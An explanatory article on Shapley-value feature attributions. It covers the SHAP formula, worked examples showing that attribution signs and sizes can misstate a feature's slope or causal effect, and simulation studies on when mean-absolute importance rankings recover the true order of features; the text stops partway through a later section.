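# Shapley-value feature importance: why it ranks variables well but often misstates the direction and size of their effects

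## What do Shapley attributions and importance rankings measure?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. In machine learning, the participants are a model's inputs and the result is one of its predictions. Each input gets a positive or negative number, which is its share of the credit for that prediction. Analysts commonly average the sizes of these numbers over many predictions and use the averages to rank the inputs by importance.

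Shapley attributions are easy to mistake for effects. A positive attribution for a patient's blood pressure in a prediction of disease risk does not by itself imply that higher pressure raises the predicted risk, or that a treatment to lower it would help.

### Features, models and credit

A feature is one measured property of a case, such as a patient's age or a loan applicant's income. A fitted model is a rule, learned by a computer from past cases, for turning a new case's features into a numerical prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature's value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can read a feature's role from its coefficient. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this approach does not extend to the most widely used models. Neural networks and tree ensembles (which combine many small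 branching rules) perform too many operations for anyone to find a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. People therefore want methods that assign each feature a number after the model has been fitted.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes players joining a group one at a time, with every order equally likely. A player's value is the average amount that their arrival adds to what the group can earn. In one of the paper's examples, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. One player holds a left glove and two players each hold a right glove. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they arrive first. This happens in four of the six possible orders, so their value is about 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving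 second, straight after the owner of the left glove. This happens in one of the six orders, so their value is about 17 cents.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in papers of 2010 and 2014, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. It became widely used after Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form and that Shapley's rule was the only one of that form with certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP. The name now refers to a family of algorithms and the software that runs them.

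### The formula and a case with two features

For a model with $M$ features, the Shapley attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S is any group of features that excludes $i$ (including the empty group), and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial, so $3!=3\times2\times1$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output for this case when one knows only the features in $S$. The bracket is how much that expected output changes when one also learns feature $i$. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

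Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a model small enough to work through by hand. It scores a patient's risk of some disease at 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20. That average is the baseline, the reference prediction for a patient about whom one knows nothing. Now take a patient with both symptoms. Given the fever alone, the expected output is 40, because half of feverish patients also cough. Given the cough alone it is 40 as well. There are two orders to consider:

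- Fever, then cough: the fever lifts the expected output from 20 to 40 and earns 20; the cough lifts it from 40 to 80 and earns 40.
- Cough, then fever: the cough earns 20 and the fever earns 40.

Each symptom averages 30 points. Lundberg and colleagues showed this model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the symptoms. The most common answer was an even split.

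The two attributions add up to 60, which is the prediction of 80 minus the baseline of 20. This holds for every model and every case:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=f(x)-\text{baseline},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for the case $x$. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. Shapley's rule also gives equal credit to features that contribute equally to every group, and none to a feature that never changes the expected output. When two games are added together, so are their attributions. No other rule meets all these conditions. Lundberg and Lee reach the same rule by way of a condition they call consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, the feature's attribution must not fall. These are real guarantees, and much of the method's appeal rests on them. But they govern the division of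 a fixed total for a fixed case. None of them concerns what the output would be if a feature took a different value.

The total is measured from the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. Software usually avoids such an arbitrary baseline by averaging the model's output over a background sample. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), a climate-modelling study, used 2,000 background samples to set the baseline and then explained a neural network's output on 1,000 others. According to the paper, a positive attribution means that the feature pushed the output for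 a given sample above the baseline, and a negative one means that it pushed the output below.

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs blank, so computing $v(S)$ requires a way to handle the features outside $S$, written $\bar S$. The interventional, or marginal, value function keeps the features in $S$ at the case's own values and averages the model's output over values of the other features drawn without regard to the known ones, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$. As Chen and colleagues point out, the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the people or things they describe. The conditional, or observational, value function instead averages over the values that the missing features tend to take in cases that share the known ones, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but because these averages are hard to estimate, they offered approximations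 that treat the features as independent. The two functions agree when features are independent, like the fever and cough above, but can differ, even in sign, when features are correlated. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

### From single attributions to a ranking

The same arithmetic gives attributions for all four kinds of patient in the fever-and-cough model.

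| Fever | Cough | Prediction | Attribution of fever | Attribution of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| yes | no | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| no | yes | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| no | no | 0 | −10 | −10 |

A plain average of either column of attributions is zero, because the positive and negative entries cancel. To compare features, analysts drop the signs first. The global importance of a feature is its mean absolute attribution over $n$ cases,

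$$I_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_i^{(j)}\bigr|,$$

where $\phi_i^{(j)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in case $j$. Here it comes to 20 for each symptom, a tie. Lundberg and colleagues then alter the model so that a cough adds a further 10 points whether or not there is a fever. Fever stays at 20 and cough rises to 25, as it should. Two older importance measures for tree models, one that counts how often the trees split on a feature and one that adds up how much those splits reduce the error, put fever ahead of cough in the altered model. On this small test, at least, mean absolute attribution is the better way to rank.

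Readers see most of these results in one of two plots. The bar chart has one bar per feature, and according to the SHAP documentation's *bar plot* page, each bar's length is the feature's mean absolute attribution. Every bar in this global chart is positive, so it doesn't show direction. The same function draws signed bars when an analyst passes it a single case, so readers need to know which kind of chart they are looking at.

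The beeswarm plot, a summary made of coloured dots, shows individual attributions as well as the ranking. Each feature has a row, with one dot per case. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour runs from blue for low values of the feature to red for high ones. Dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. Lundberg and colleagues introduced the plot in 2018 with a model of mortality among 9,932 participants in an American health survey. Age ranked first, and its dots changed smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right. Systolic blood pressure had large attributions only for the minority of people in whom it was high. The SHAP documentation's *beeswarm plot* page warns that the default order, by mean absolute attribution, gives more weight to broad average influence than to rare but large influence, and shows how to sort by the largest absolute attribution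 instead.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents the dot summary as a display of the magnitude, prevalence and direction of a feature's effect. Readers have to combine a dot's colour and position to judge direction. A dot to the right of zero means only that this person's value pushed this prediction above the baseline, and the dot may be blue, which marks a low value. If a row has red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, people with higher values tend to receive higher attributions. This pattern compares different people, so it does not show how the prediction would change if one person's value changed while everything else about that person stayed the same.

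### Slopes

Measuring the direction and size of a feature's effect requires a slope. The local slope of feature $i$ is the change in the model's output per unit change in that feature at a given input, with the other features held fixed. For a smooth model, it is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$. A tree ensemble's output changes in jumps, so analysts can raise the feature by a chosen step, run the model again and divide the change in output by the step. For a yes-or-no feature such as fever, the equivalent is the output with fever minus the output without it. Below, "direction" means the sign of a slope.

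The average slope, also called the average marginal effect, is the mean of the local slopes over a sample. It can be zero even when the feature matters in every case, for example if the output rises by two points per unit for half the cases and falls by two for the other half. For this reason, *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) argues against summarising a non-linear model with one average and proposes separate averages for separate regions of the data.

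Attributions and slopes have different units. If a model predicts risk in points, the attribution of blood pressure is measured in points, while its slope is measured in points per millimetre of mercury. Unlike a slope, an attribution also depends on a baseline. In a linear model with independent features, an attribution is the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a steep slope can have an attribution near zero if its value is close to average.

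### Three questions that readers confuse

The second row of the table, a patient with a fever and no cough, shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The fever has an attribution of +10, but removing it from the patient's record leaves the model's output at 0, because without a cough the fever makes no difference. Both numbers are correct. The attribution measures how much the fever moved this prediction away from the baseline, and it is +10 because learning of the fever raised the expected output by that much on average over the two orders. The change of zero measures how the model responds when the feature changes.

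Neither number measures what would happen if a symptom changed in the actual patient. For a patient with both symptoms, deleting the cough from the record lowers the predicted risk from 80 to 0. Stopping the cough with syrup would change the record in the same way, but it would not affect the disease.

The word "effect" can thus refer to the fitted model's slope, the association in the data, or the causal effect. The association is how outcomes differ between cases with high and low values of the feature, whatever else differs between those cases. The causal effect is how the outcome would change if someone changed the feature. Because a model learns from associations, even a perfect account of its slopes may not reveal causes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes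 are high.

People understandably mistake Shapley attributions for the effects of changing a variable, because they seldom want an account of departures from a baseline. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a loan applicant who wonders whether a higher income would be enough to get the loan, and a doctor who asks how far the prediction for a patient would shift if the patient's blood pressure were different. A list of Shapley attributions gives them a signed number for income or blood pressure, with no indication that the number doesn't measure the effect of such a change.

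An importance ranking ignores the signs of the attributions. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) separates importance from direction in a simulation with a known response function. The simulated data included two features with linear effects, one with a symmetric curved effect, a pair that acted only in combination, and several that were redundant or irrelevant. The researchers ranked the features by mean absolute attribution, kept the top few, and fitted a linear approximation to the response to estimate the direction of each one's effect. Over 100 repetitions, the approximation always had the right sign for the two linear features. Many of the other high-ranking features had no clear direction, and the importance ranking agreed only moderately with a ranking by coefficient size.

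A feature can therefore rank high even though the sign of its attribution does not indicate the direction of its effect and the size does not indicate its slope. Nonlinear effects and interactions explain part of this mismatch, but it also occurs in linear models, where every slope is constant.

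## Why can a Shapley value be negative when the feature's effect is positive?

In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its slope times the difference between the feature and its average. When the feature is below its average, that difference is negative, so a positive slope gives a negative Shapley value.

### Deriving the formula

A linear model with $M$ features computes

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\beta_jx_j.$$

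The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the slope of feature $i$ at every input. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of feature $i$ in the background sample.

The interventional value function averages the output over background values of the features outside $S$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each of these features enters at its mean:

$$v(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\mu_j.$$

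The baseline, $v(\emptyset)$, is the value when no features are known. In a linear model, it equals the prediction for an imaginary case in which every feature is at its average.

Now add feature $i$ to the known ones. Its term changes from $\beta_i\mu_i$ to $\beta_ix_i$ and every other term stays as it was, so

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $S$. Feature $i$ adds the same amount whether it comes first, last or anywhere in between, and the average over all orders is that same amount:

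$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i).$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives this proof for the conditional value function. The proof assumes that the features are independent, because otherwise knowing one feature would shift the expected values of the others. The interventional function doesn't need this assumption. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same expression for SHAP values.

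The formula is older than SHAP. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, start from it and use an existing name for it, the "situational importance" of a feature's value. They describe it as the feature's contribution at its actual value minus its expected contribution. Their example is the model $2x_1-3x_2+4$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so both means are 0 and the baseline is 4. At the input (1/2, 1/3) the attributions are +1 and −1. Their signs match those of the slopes, +2 and −3, but only because both values lie above their means. At (−1/2, −1/3) the prediction is still 4, but the attributions are −1 and +1.

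### An example with both signs reversed

For example, a model might output $2x_1-x_2$. Both features have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. The case to explain is (−1, −3), one standard deviation below the mean on each feature. The model predicts $2(-1)-(-3)=1$, and the baseline is 0.

The expected output is −2 when only $x_1$ is known, 3 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the expected output from 0 to −2, and $x_2$ then moves it from −2 to 1. If $x_2$ comes first, it moves the expected output from 0 to 3, and $x_1$ then moves it from 3 to 1. In either order, $x_1$ contributes −2 and $x_2$ contributes +3.

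| Feature | Slope | Value | Distance from mean | Attribution | Output if the feature rises by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | +2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | rises from 1 to 3 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | −3 | −3 | +3 | falls from 1 to 0 |

The attributions add up to 1, as local accuracy requires, but each has the opposite sign to its feature's slope. Anyone who read the signs as directions would wrongly conclude that increasing $x_1$ lowers the output and increasing $x_2$ raises it.

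In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated 5,000 loan applications from a rule they had written and trained a neural network to predict approval. Under the rule, delinquent payments count against an applicant. Yet for a fictional applicant called John, delinquency had the largest positive attribution of any feature. John had no delinquent payments, while the simulated applicants ranged evenly from 0 to 24. The attribution was positive because having far fewer delinquencies than average raised his predicted chance of approval, though more delinquencies would have lowered it.

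The same explanation gives John a negative attribution for being married, which the formula does not account for. Being married slightly helps an applicant under the true rule, and because half the applicants are married, John's value for this yes-or-no feature is above the average. A positive slope and a positive distance from the mean should give a positive attribution, so the wrong sign must come from what the network had learned or from how the software approximated the attribution. An attribution can therefore have the opposite sign to the true effect even when subtracting the mean does not reverse the sign.

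### How often the sign flips

In a linear model, a feature with a positive slope has a positive attribution when its value is above the mean and a negative one when it is below. A negative slope reverses these signs. In both cases, the attribution has the same sign as the slope only when the feature's value is above its mean, so sign agreement is the share of cases above the mean. If the feature's distribution is symmetric, that share is half, which is no better than chance.

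The signs can disagree more often when a feature is skewed. A few very high incomes pull the mean above what most people earn, so in a linear model of creditworthiness most applicants would get an income attribution with the opposite sign to the slope. The share of people affected can be even larger for a rare condition. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition that adds 10 points to the predicted risk. The mean of this yes-or-no feature is 0.1, so patients with the condition receive +9 and the other nine in ten receive −1, even though the condition only raises the risk.

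When a feature's value equals its mean, its attribution is zero, however steep the slope. Ragodos and colleagues point out that a case with average values throughout would make every feature look unimportant. The interventional value function also always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this property uninformativeness, and the conditional value function lacks it. A zero in one person's explanation may therefore mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the person's value for it is average.

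More generally, the sign of a Shapley value cannot indicate the direction of an effect because reversing a feature's scale reverses the slope but leaves the value unchanged. When high becomes low and the model is rewritten to match, the distance from the mean also changes sign, so its product with the slope stays the same. Chen and colleagues observe this with gender in a linear model, where a person's attribution does not depend on which gender is coded as 1 once the baseline is the mean. In the earlier example, with a coefficient of −10 for men and men making up half the sample, a man receives −5 under either coding. This is a merit in an attribution, since an arbitrary choice of code should not alter the explanation.

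### Reading the size

Changing a feature's units similarly leaves its attribution unchanged, because the attribution is measured only in units of the output. If a model takes income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its slope for income becomes a thousand times larger and every distance from the mean becomes a thousand times smaller, so the two changes cancel.

An attribution can therefore double just because the case is twice as far from the mean. In the two-feature model, a case with $x_1=-2$ gets an attribution of −4, while the case above got −2, but one more unit of $x_1$ adds 2 to the output for both. Comparing attributions across features can also mislead. In the case above, the attribution of $x_2$ is larger in magnitude than that of $x_1$ (3 against 2), even though its slope is half as steep, because the case lies three units from the mean on $x_2$ and only one on $x_1$.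 Features that vary widely can get large attributions from shallow slopes, which also affects their importance ranking.

A single Shapley value does not determine the direction or size of a feature's effect. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to American insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) discusses an insurance pricing chart in which a driver's age of 25 adds 0.279 to the model's output. Suppose the model is linear in age. If the average driver is 35, the slope is about −0.028 per year. If the average is 45, the slope is half that. If the average is 20, the slope is about +0.056, so the output rises with age. The chart is consistent with all three slopes because it doesn't show the average age. Sheh warns that such a chart holds only for the one case and does not show how the output responds to a small change. Dividing the attribution by the difference between the driver's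 age and the average would recover the slope exactly in a linear model, but not in general.

### What each summary throws away

Averaging over many cases might seem to solve the problem, and for the signed attributions the formula gives the average directly. If $\bar x_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ among the $n$ cases explained, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_i^{(j)}=\beta_i(\bar x_i-\mu_i).$$

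When the explained cases and the background sample have the same mean, the result is zero for every feature, whatever its slope, as it was for fever and cough.

In practice the two means often differ a little because analysts draw the samples separately, so the signed average comes out slightly positive or negative by chance. It can also be far from zero for a reason unrelated to the direction of the effect. Suppose an analyst explains only a subgroup whose $x_1$ averages −0.5. The slope of $x_1$ is still +2, but its average attribution is −1 because the subgroup has low values of $x_1$.

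People do use this number as a guide to action. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 papers from the business literature that had used SHAP or LIME, another method for explaining single predictions. They found that 42 per cent of the papers drew conclusions about the data, although the method supports only conclusions about the model. One passage they quote recommends features with a positive mean SHAP value on the grounds that they have positive effects. Another reads, "Positive SHAP values indicate that the variable has a facilitative effect". Such statements infer the model's slope from the attribution, and then infer the feature's effect in the world from that slope. The linear formula shows that the first inference fails, even for a model that matches the real relationship perfectly.

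Global importance drops the signs of the attributions so that they don't cancel, but this also removes the direction of the effect, since $|\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)|$ is the same for a slope of +2 and a slope of −2. The SHAP documentation illustrates this with two plots for a model that predicts whether an American adult earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s. In the ordinary dot plot, young people appear as blue dots with negative attributions, which means, according to the documentation, that they are less likely to earn that much. The second plot takes the absolute value of every attribution and colors all the dots red. It still shows how the sizes vary from person to person, but not whether the young or the old have higher predictions.

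The ordinary dot plot keeps direction because it shows the feature's value alongside the attribution. Subtract the attributions of two cases, $a$ and $b$, and the mean drops out:

$$\phi_i^{(a)}-\phi_i^{(b)}=\beta_i\bigl(x_i^{(a)}-x_i^{(b)}\bigr).$$

So in a linear model, if a feature has a positive slope, the case with the higher value of that feature also has the higher attribution, even if both attributions are negative. The order of the colours in each row shows the direction of the effect. The row for $x_1$ runs from blue on the left to red on the right, and the row for $x_2$ runs from red to blue.

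The plot shows much less about steepness. Colour gives only a rough idea of a feature's value, and the width of a row reflects both the slope and the spread of the feature, so the row for $x_2$ is wider than the row for $x_1$ despite the shallower slope. A scatter plot of attribution against feature value shows steepness more clearly. Sheh describes it as the same information turned sideways, with position in place of colour. For a linear model, the points lie on a straight line that crosses zero at the feature's mean, and the line's gradient is the coefficient. Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew lines of this kind for their two-feature example and noted that a reader could work out any prediction by hand by reading off one contribution per feature and adding the average prediction. If an effect is curved, the gradient changes with the feature's value.

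### A correct answer to a different question

The method is working as designed here. Štrumbelj and Kononenko could have used the coefficient alone but chose to subtract the mean. They grant that the coefficients of a linear model with standardised features can serve as measures of global importance, but argue that in practice people are more interested in how a particular value influences the prediction. If "influence" means a comparison with a typical value, the attribution is the exact answer to that question.

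Often we do want to know why a prediction differs from the average. Slides for the university course Interpretable Machine Learning explain a forecast of 2,573 bicycle hires, when the average forecast is 4,515. Temperature has an attribution of −1,654, wind speed −322 and humidity +34, which together account for the whole gap of 1,942. The forecast is therefore low mostly because of the temperature. A list of slopes would explain this poorly, because slopes do not add up to the gap, and a steep slope explains none of it if the feature is at its average. But the −1,654 doesn't show whether the day was too cold or too hot, so it doesn't show how a few more degrees would change the forecast.

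Štrumbelj and Kononenko give another argument against judging a feature by changing it alone. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two yes-or-no features is present and 0 if neither is, with each feature present half the time, independently of the other. The average output is 0.75. For a case with both features the output is 1, and removing either one leaves it at 1. A measure based on single changes therefore gives both features zero and leaves the rise of 0.25 above the average unexplained. Under Shapley's rule, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Each comes first in half the orderings, so each receives 0.125. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also ran a controlled experiment with 122 students, and the results suggested that such explanations improved the students' understanding of a model.

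Ragodos and colleagues call the changing sign of the same formula an undesirable property that makes SHAP inherently misaligned with marginal effects, their term for slopes in the data. They are right about the misalignment, but it is a problem only for people who use attributions to estimate marginal effects. The survey of business papers suggests that many do. The vocabulary has added to the confusion. Štrumbelj and Kononenko themselves write that a feature with a positive situational importance "increases the prediction", and readers can easily miss that the increase is relative to an average value of that feature.

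The defence also depends on somebody wanting the comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) considers a rejected credit applicant with a feature whose attribution is "protective", meaning that it lowers the model's prediction of rejection relative to the background. The applicant learns that the feature's value compares well with typical ones, but not how to change it to get the loan, nor which features did most to cause the rejection. The paper adds that applicants with new accounts and no mortgage may learn more from a comparison with people in a similar financial position than from one with average customers, many of whom own homes.

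Switching between such reference groups can reverse the sign of an attribution even when the model stays the same. In the two-feature example, where the slope is always +2, $x_1=-1$ gets an attribution of −2 against a background that averages 0, and +2 against a background that averages −2. Sarpong and Commey show that attributions for a single prediction change with the baseline, and conclude that both sets are valid answers to different comparison questions. The typical case may not exist. For example, Chen and colleagues note that the mean of a gender variable may be half female and half male, a value that no one in the data has.

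Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) are more sceptical. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they argue that the game behind Shapley explanations does not match their proposed uses, and they advise against such explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. A linear model with a stated background sample is arguably one of those settings, since each attribution is a known slope times a known distance, but it is also where people need attributions least. With a neural network or a tree ensemble, the attribution may be the only signed number the user has for each feature.

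## When does the importance ranking come out right?

Global importance omits the sign of an effect but reflects its strength. In a linear model, it equals the size of the feature's slope multiplied by the feature's typical distance from its mean. It is therefore a sound way to rank features by how much they move predictions in a given population, though it is poorly suited to comparing their slopes.

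### Slope times spread

In a linear model, the attribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. The slope is the same for every case, so it comes out of the average:

$$I_i=|\beta_i|\;\mathbb{E}|X_i-\mu_i|.$$

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, its average distance from the mean. For a normally distributed feature with standard deviation $\sigma_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}|X_i-\mu_i|=2\sigma_i\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz=\sigma_i\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx0.80\,\sigma_i,$$

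and so $I_i\approx0.80\,|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i$. This holds under both value functions if the features are independent, and under the interventional one even if they are not.

In the model $2x_1-x_2$, the standard deviations were 1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. The importance of $x_1$ is 0.798 × 2 × 1 = 1.60, and that of $x_2$ is 0.798 × 1 × 3 = 2.39. Although the slope of $x_2$ is half as steep, it ranks first because it varies three times as much.

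Ranking by spread is practical because importance, like the attributions behind it, does not depend on the variables' units. Slopes do, so we can't sensibly compare a slope per year of age with a slope per dollar of income. But importance does depend on the population. In a subgroup where $x_2$ has a standard deviation of only 1, its importance drops to 0.80 and it falls to second place, although the model is the same.

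The factor of 0.80 applies only to normal features. For a yes-or-no feature present in a share $p$ of cases, the mean absolute deviation is $2p(1-p)$. A condition that affects one patient in ten and adds 10 points to the predicted risk has an importance of 10 × 0.18 = 1.8. A condition that affects half of patients and adds 4 points has an importance of 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 and ranks higher. Multiplying the slopes by standard deviations instead would give 3 and 2, and the rare condition would rank first. When features have differently shaped distributions, the order can depend on how the analyst measures spread.

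The formula describes an average over many cases, so the order within a single prediction can differ. With independent normal features, $x_2$ has the larger attribution in a single prediction with probability $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{2}{3}$, or about 63 per cent, and the order is reversed in the other 37 per cent. This is one reason to treat the global ranking separately from rankings within single predictions, which did poorly in the simulations of Ragodos and colleagues.

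### Simulations with a known order

Researchers who simulate data write the rule that produces the outcomes, so they can compare an importance ranking with the truth. They still have to choose how to define the true order, and studies define it differently.

Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, ranked features by the strength of their effect on the hazard, the momentary risk of an event such as death. They simulated five features whose effects on the log hazard increased in size by even steps and alternated in sign, then trained neural networks to predict survival. Two Shapley-based methods, one that samples groups of features and one that uses the network's gradients, gave nearly identical rankings over 300 test cases, and both matched the true order, while a survival version of LIME did not. The alternating signs made this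 a fair test of ranking by absolute value, because a protective feature had to rank between two harmful ones. But it was also an easy test, with only five features and evenly spaced effects.

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated data sets with 50,000 rows and fifty features, in which the outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise. The order of the coefficients served as the true ranking. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each data set, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which trace the average prediction as one feature varies) and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature). They repeated the exercise 500 times and measured rank agreement for the top ten features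 with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other.

When the features were independent, rank agreement was close to 1 for all four methods and varied little between runs. The formula above implies that SHAP could match the order of the coefficients this well only if the features had similar spreads.

Agreement fell sharply when features were correlated. Its median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three strongest features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true effect moved up. The correlations between features were mild by the usual standard, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, although a minority of pairs had stronger ones. An analyst with real data sees only one such run and cannot tell whether its ranking is accurate. Cickovic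 and Serafino conclude that the methods are reliable only when features are independent, and suggest grouping related features and reporting importance for each group.

Correlation alone can't explain the whole result. It does not change a linear model's interventional attributions, so a linear regression that recovered the true coefficients of equally spread features would keep the right order under SHAP. For the order to go wrong, the model must have learned a different rule, the spreads must differ, or the software must handle absent features in another way. Tree ensembles often learn a different rule, because a tree can split on either of two features that carry similar information. The ranking may then be right about the fitted model but not about the data-generating function, which would mislead anyone who uses it to learn about the world. Correlation can also change the signs of attributions.

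### Does a proxy deserve credit?

A proxy is a feature that is not in the true rule but is correlated with one that is. If the true ranking is based on the rule's coefficients, any importance given to a proxy is a mistake. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) instead defines a feature's true importance as how much it can help predict the outcome, so a proxy has some importance.

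The value function $v(S)$ here is the largest reduction in squared prediction error achievable using only the features in $S$. Shapley's rule divides the total reduction among the features. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's share is $\beta_i^2\sigma_i^2$. For the two-feature model above, the shares are 4 and 9, which rank the features in the same order as their mean absolute Shapley values of 1.60 and 2.39.

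The two definitions differ when features are correlated. In one of the simulated rules, the outcome is the average of two similar features plus a third feature, and a fourth feature serves as a proxy for the third. If the correlation within each pair is 0.9 and every feature has a variance of 1, the third feature reduces the squared error by 1 when it comes before its proxy but only by 0.19 when it comes after, so its share is 0.595. The proxy contributes 0.81 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 0.405. The two similar features get 0.475 each. The proxy therefore gets about two-thirds as much credit as the third feature, even though its coefficient is zero. That would be useful to a hospital that could not afford the better measurement, but misleading to a researcher looking for the variables in the true rule.

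Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to predict outcomes in a new table from labelled rows, without further fitting. They compared two of these models with three kinds of boosted trees and with the elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. For the Shapley tests, each data set had ten features, six of them irrelevant, and 200 or 1,000 rows. The correlation within pairs of features was 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and they repeated each combination 50 times. They estimated importance with SAGE, which applies Shapley's rule to a model's reduction in prediction error instead of to single predictions.

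They scored three kinds of success. Support recovery is the share of truly important features among the top-ranked ones, given the correct number to pick. Rank recovery is Spearman's correlation among the features that are not irrelevant by design. Magnitude error is the typical error in a feature's share of total importance. The averages for three of their four response rules were:

| Response rule | Measure | Foundation models | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
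|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Support | 0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97 |
| Linear | Rank | 0.73–0.75 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.77 |
| Linear | Magnitude error | 0.044–0.045 | 0.044–0.047 | 0.044 |
| Curved | Support | 0.91 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.49 |
| Curved | Rank | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 | −0.04 |
| Curved | Magnitude error | 0.055–0.056 | 0.057–0.061 | 0.207 |
| Interaction only | Support | 0.95–0.96 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.36 |
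| Interaction only | Rank | 0.72–0.74 | 0.59–0.70 | −0.01 |
| Interaction only | Magnitude error | 0.056–0.057 | 0.059–0.084 | 0.238 |

The flexible models nearly always picked out the right features, even when those features acted only in combination. They were less accurate at ranking those features, partly because the scoring covers only four features, two of which are exactly tied in true importance. In the linear case, an estimate that breaks the tie but gets everything else right scores about 0.95. The other true values can also be close together, such as 0.595, 0.475 and 0.405, so small errors can swap them. The estimates of size were only rough. With ten features, the average share is 0.1, and the typical error was about 0.05.

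The elastic net's results show how much the ranking depends on the model. It ranked features as well as anything else when the true rule was linear, but had almost no rank agreement when the rule was curved or consisted of interactions, because a linear model cannot represent such rules and a Shapley method can only divide up what the model has learned. These results are for SAGE, so they support Shapley-based ranking in general more directly than they support the usual bar chart of mean absolute attributions.

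### Many features and complex interactions

An earlier test was stricter because it checked the exact contributions instead of their order. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 models, each a sum of terms of one or more features, such as $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$. They used each term's value in a given case as its true contribution. They objected to earlier tests that had used regression coefficients as the true contributions, since SHAP measures a contribution relative to its average, and they added the average back to make the comparison fair. For terms with several features, they compared the sum of those features' attributions with the term's value.

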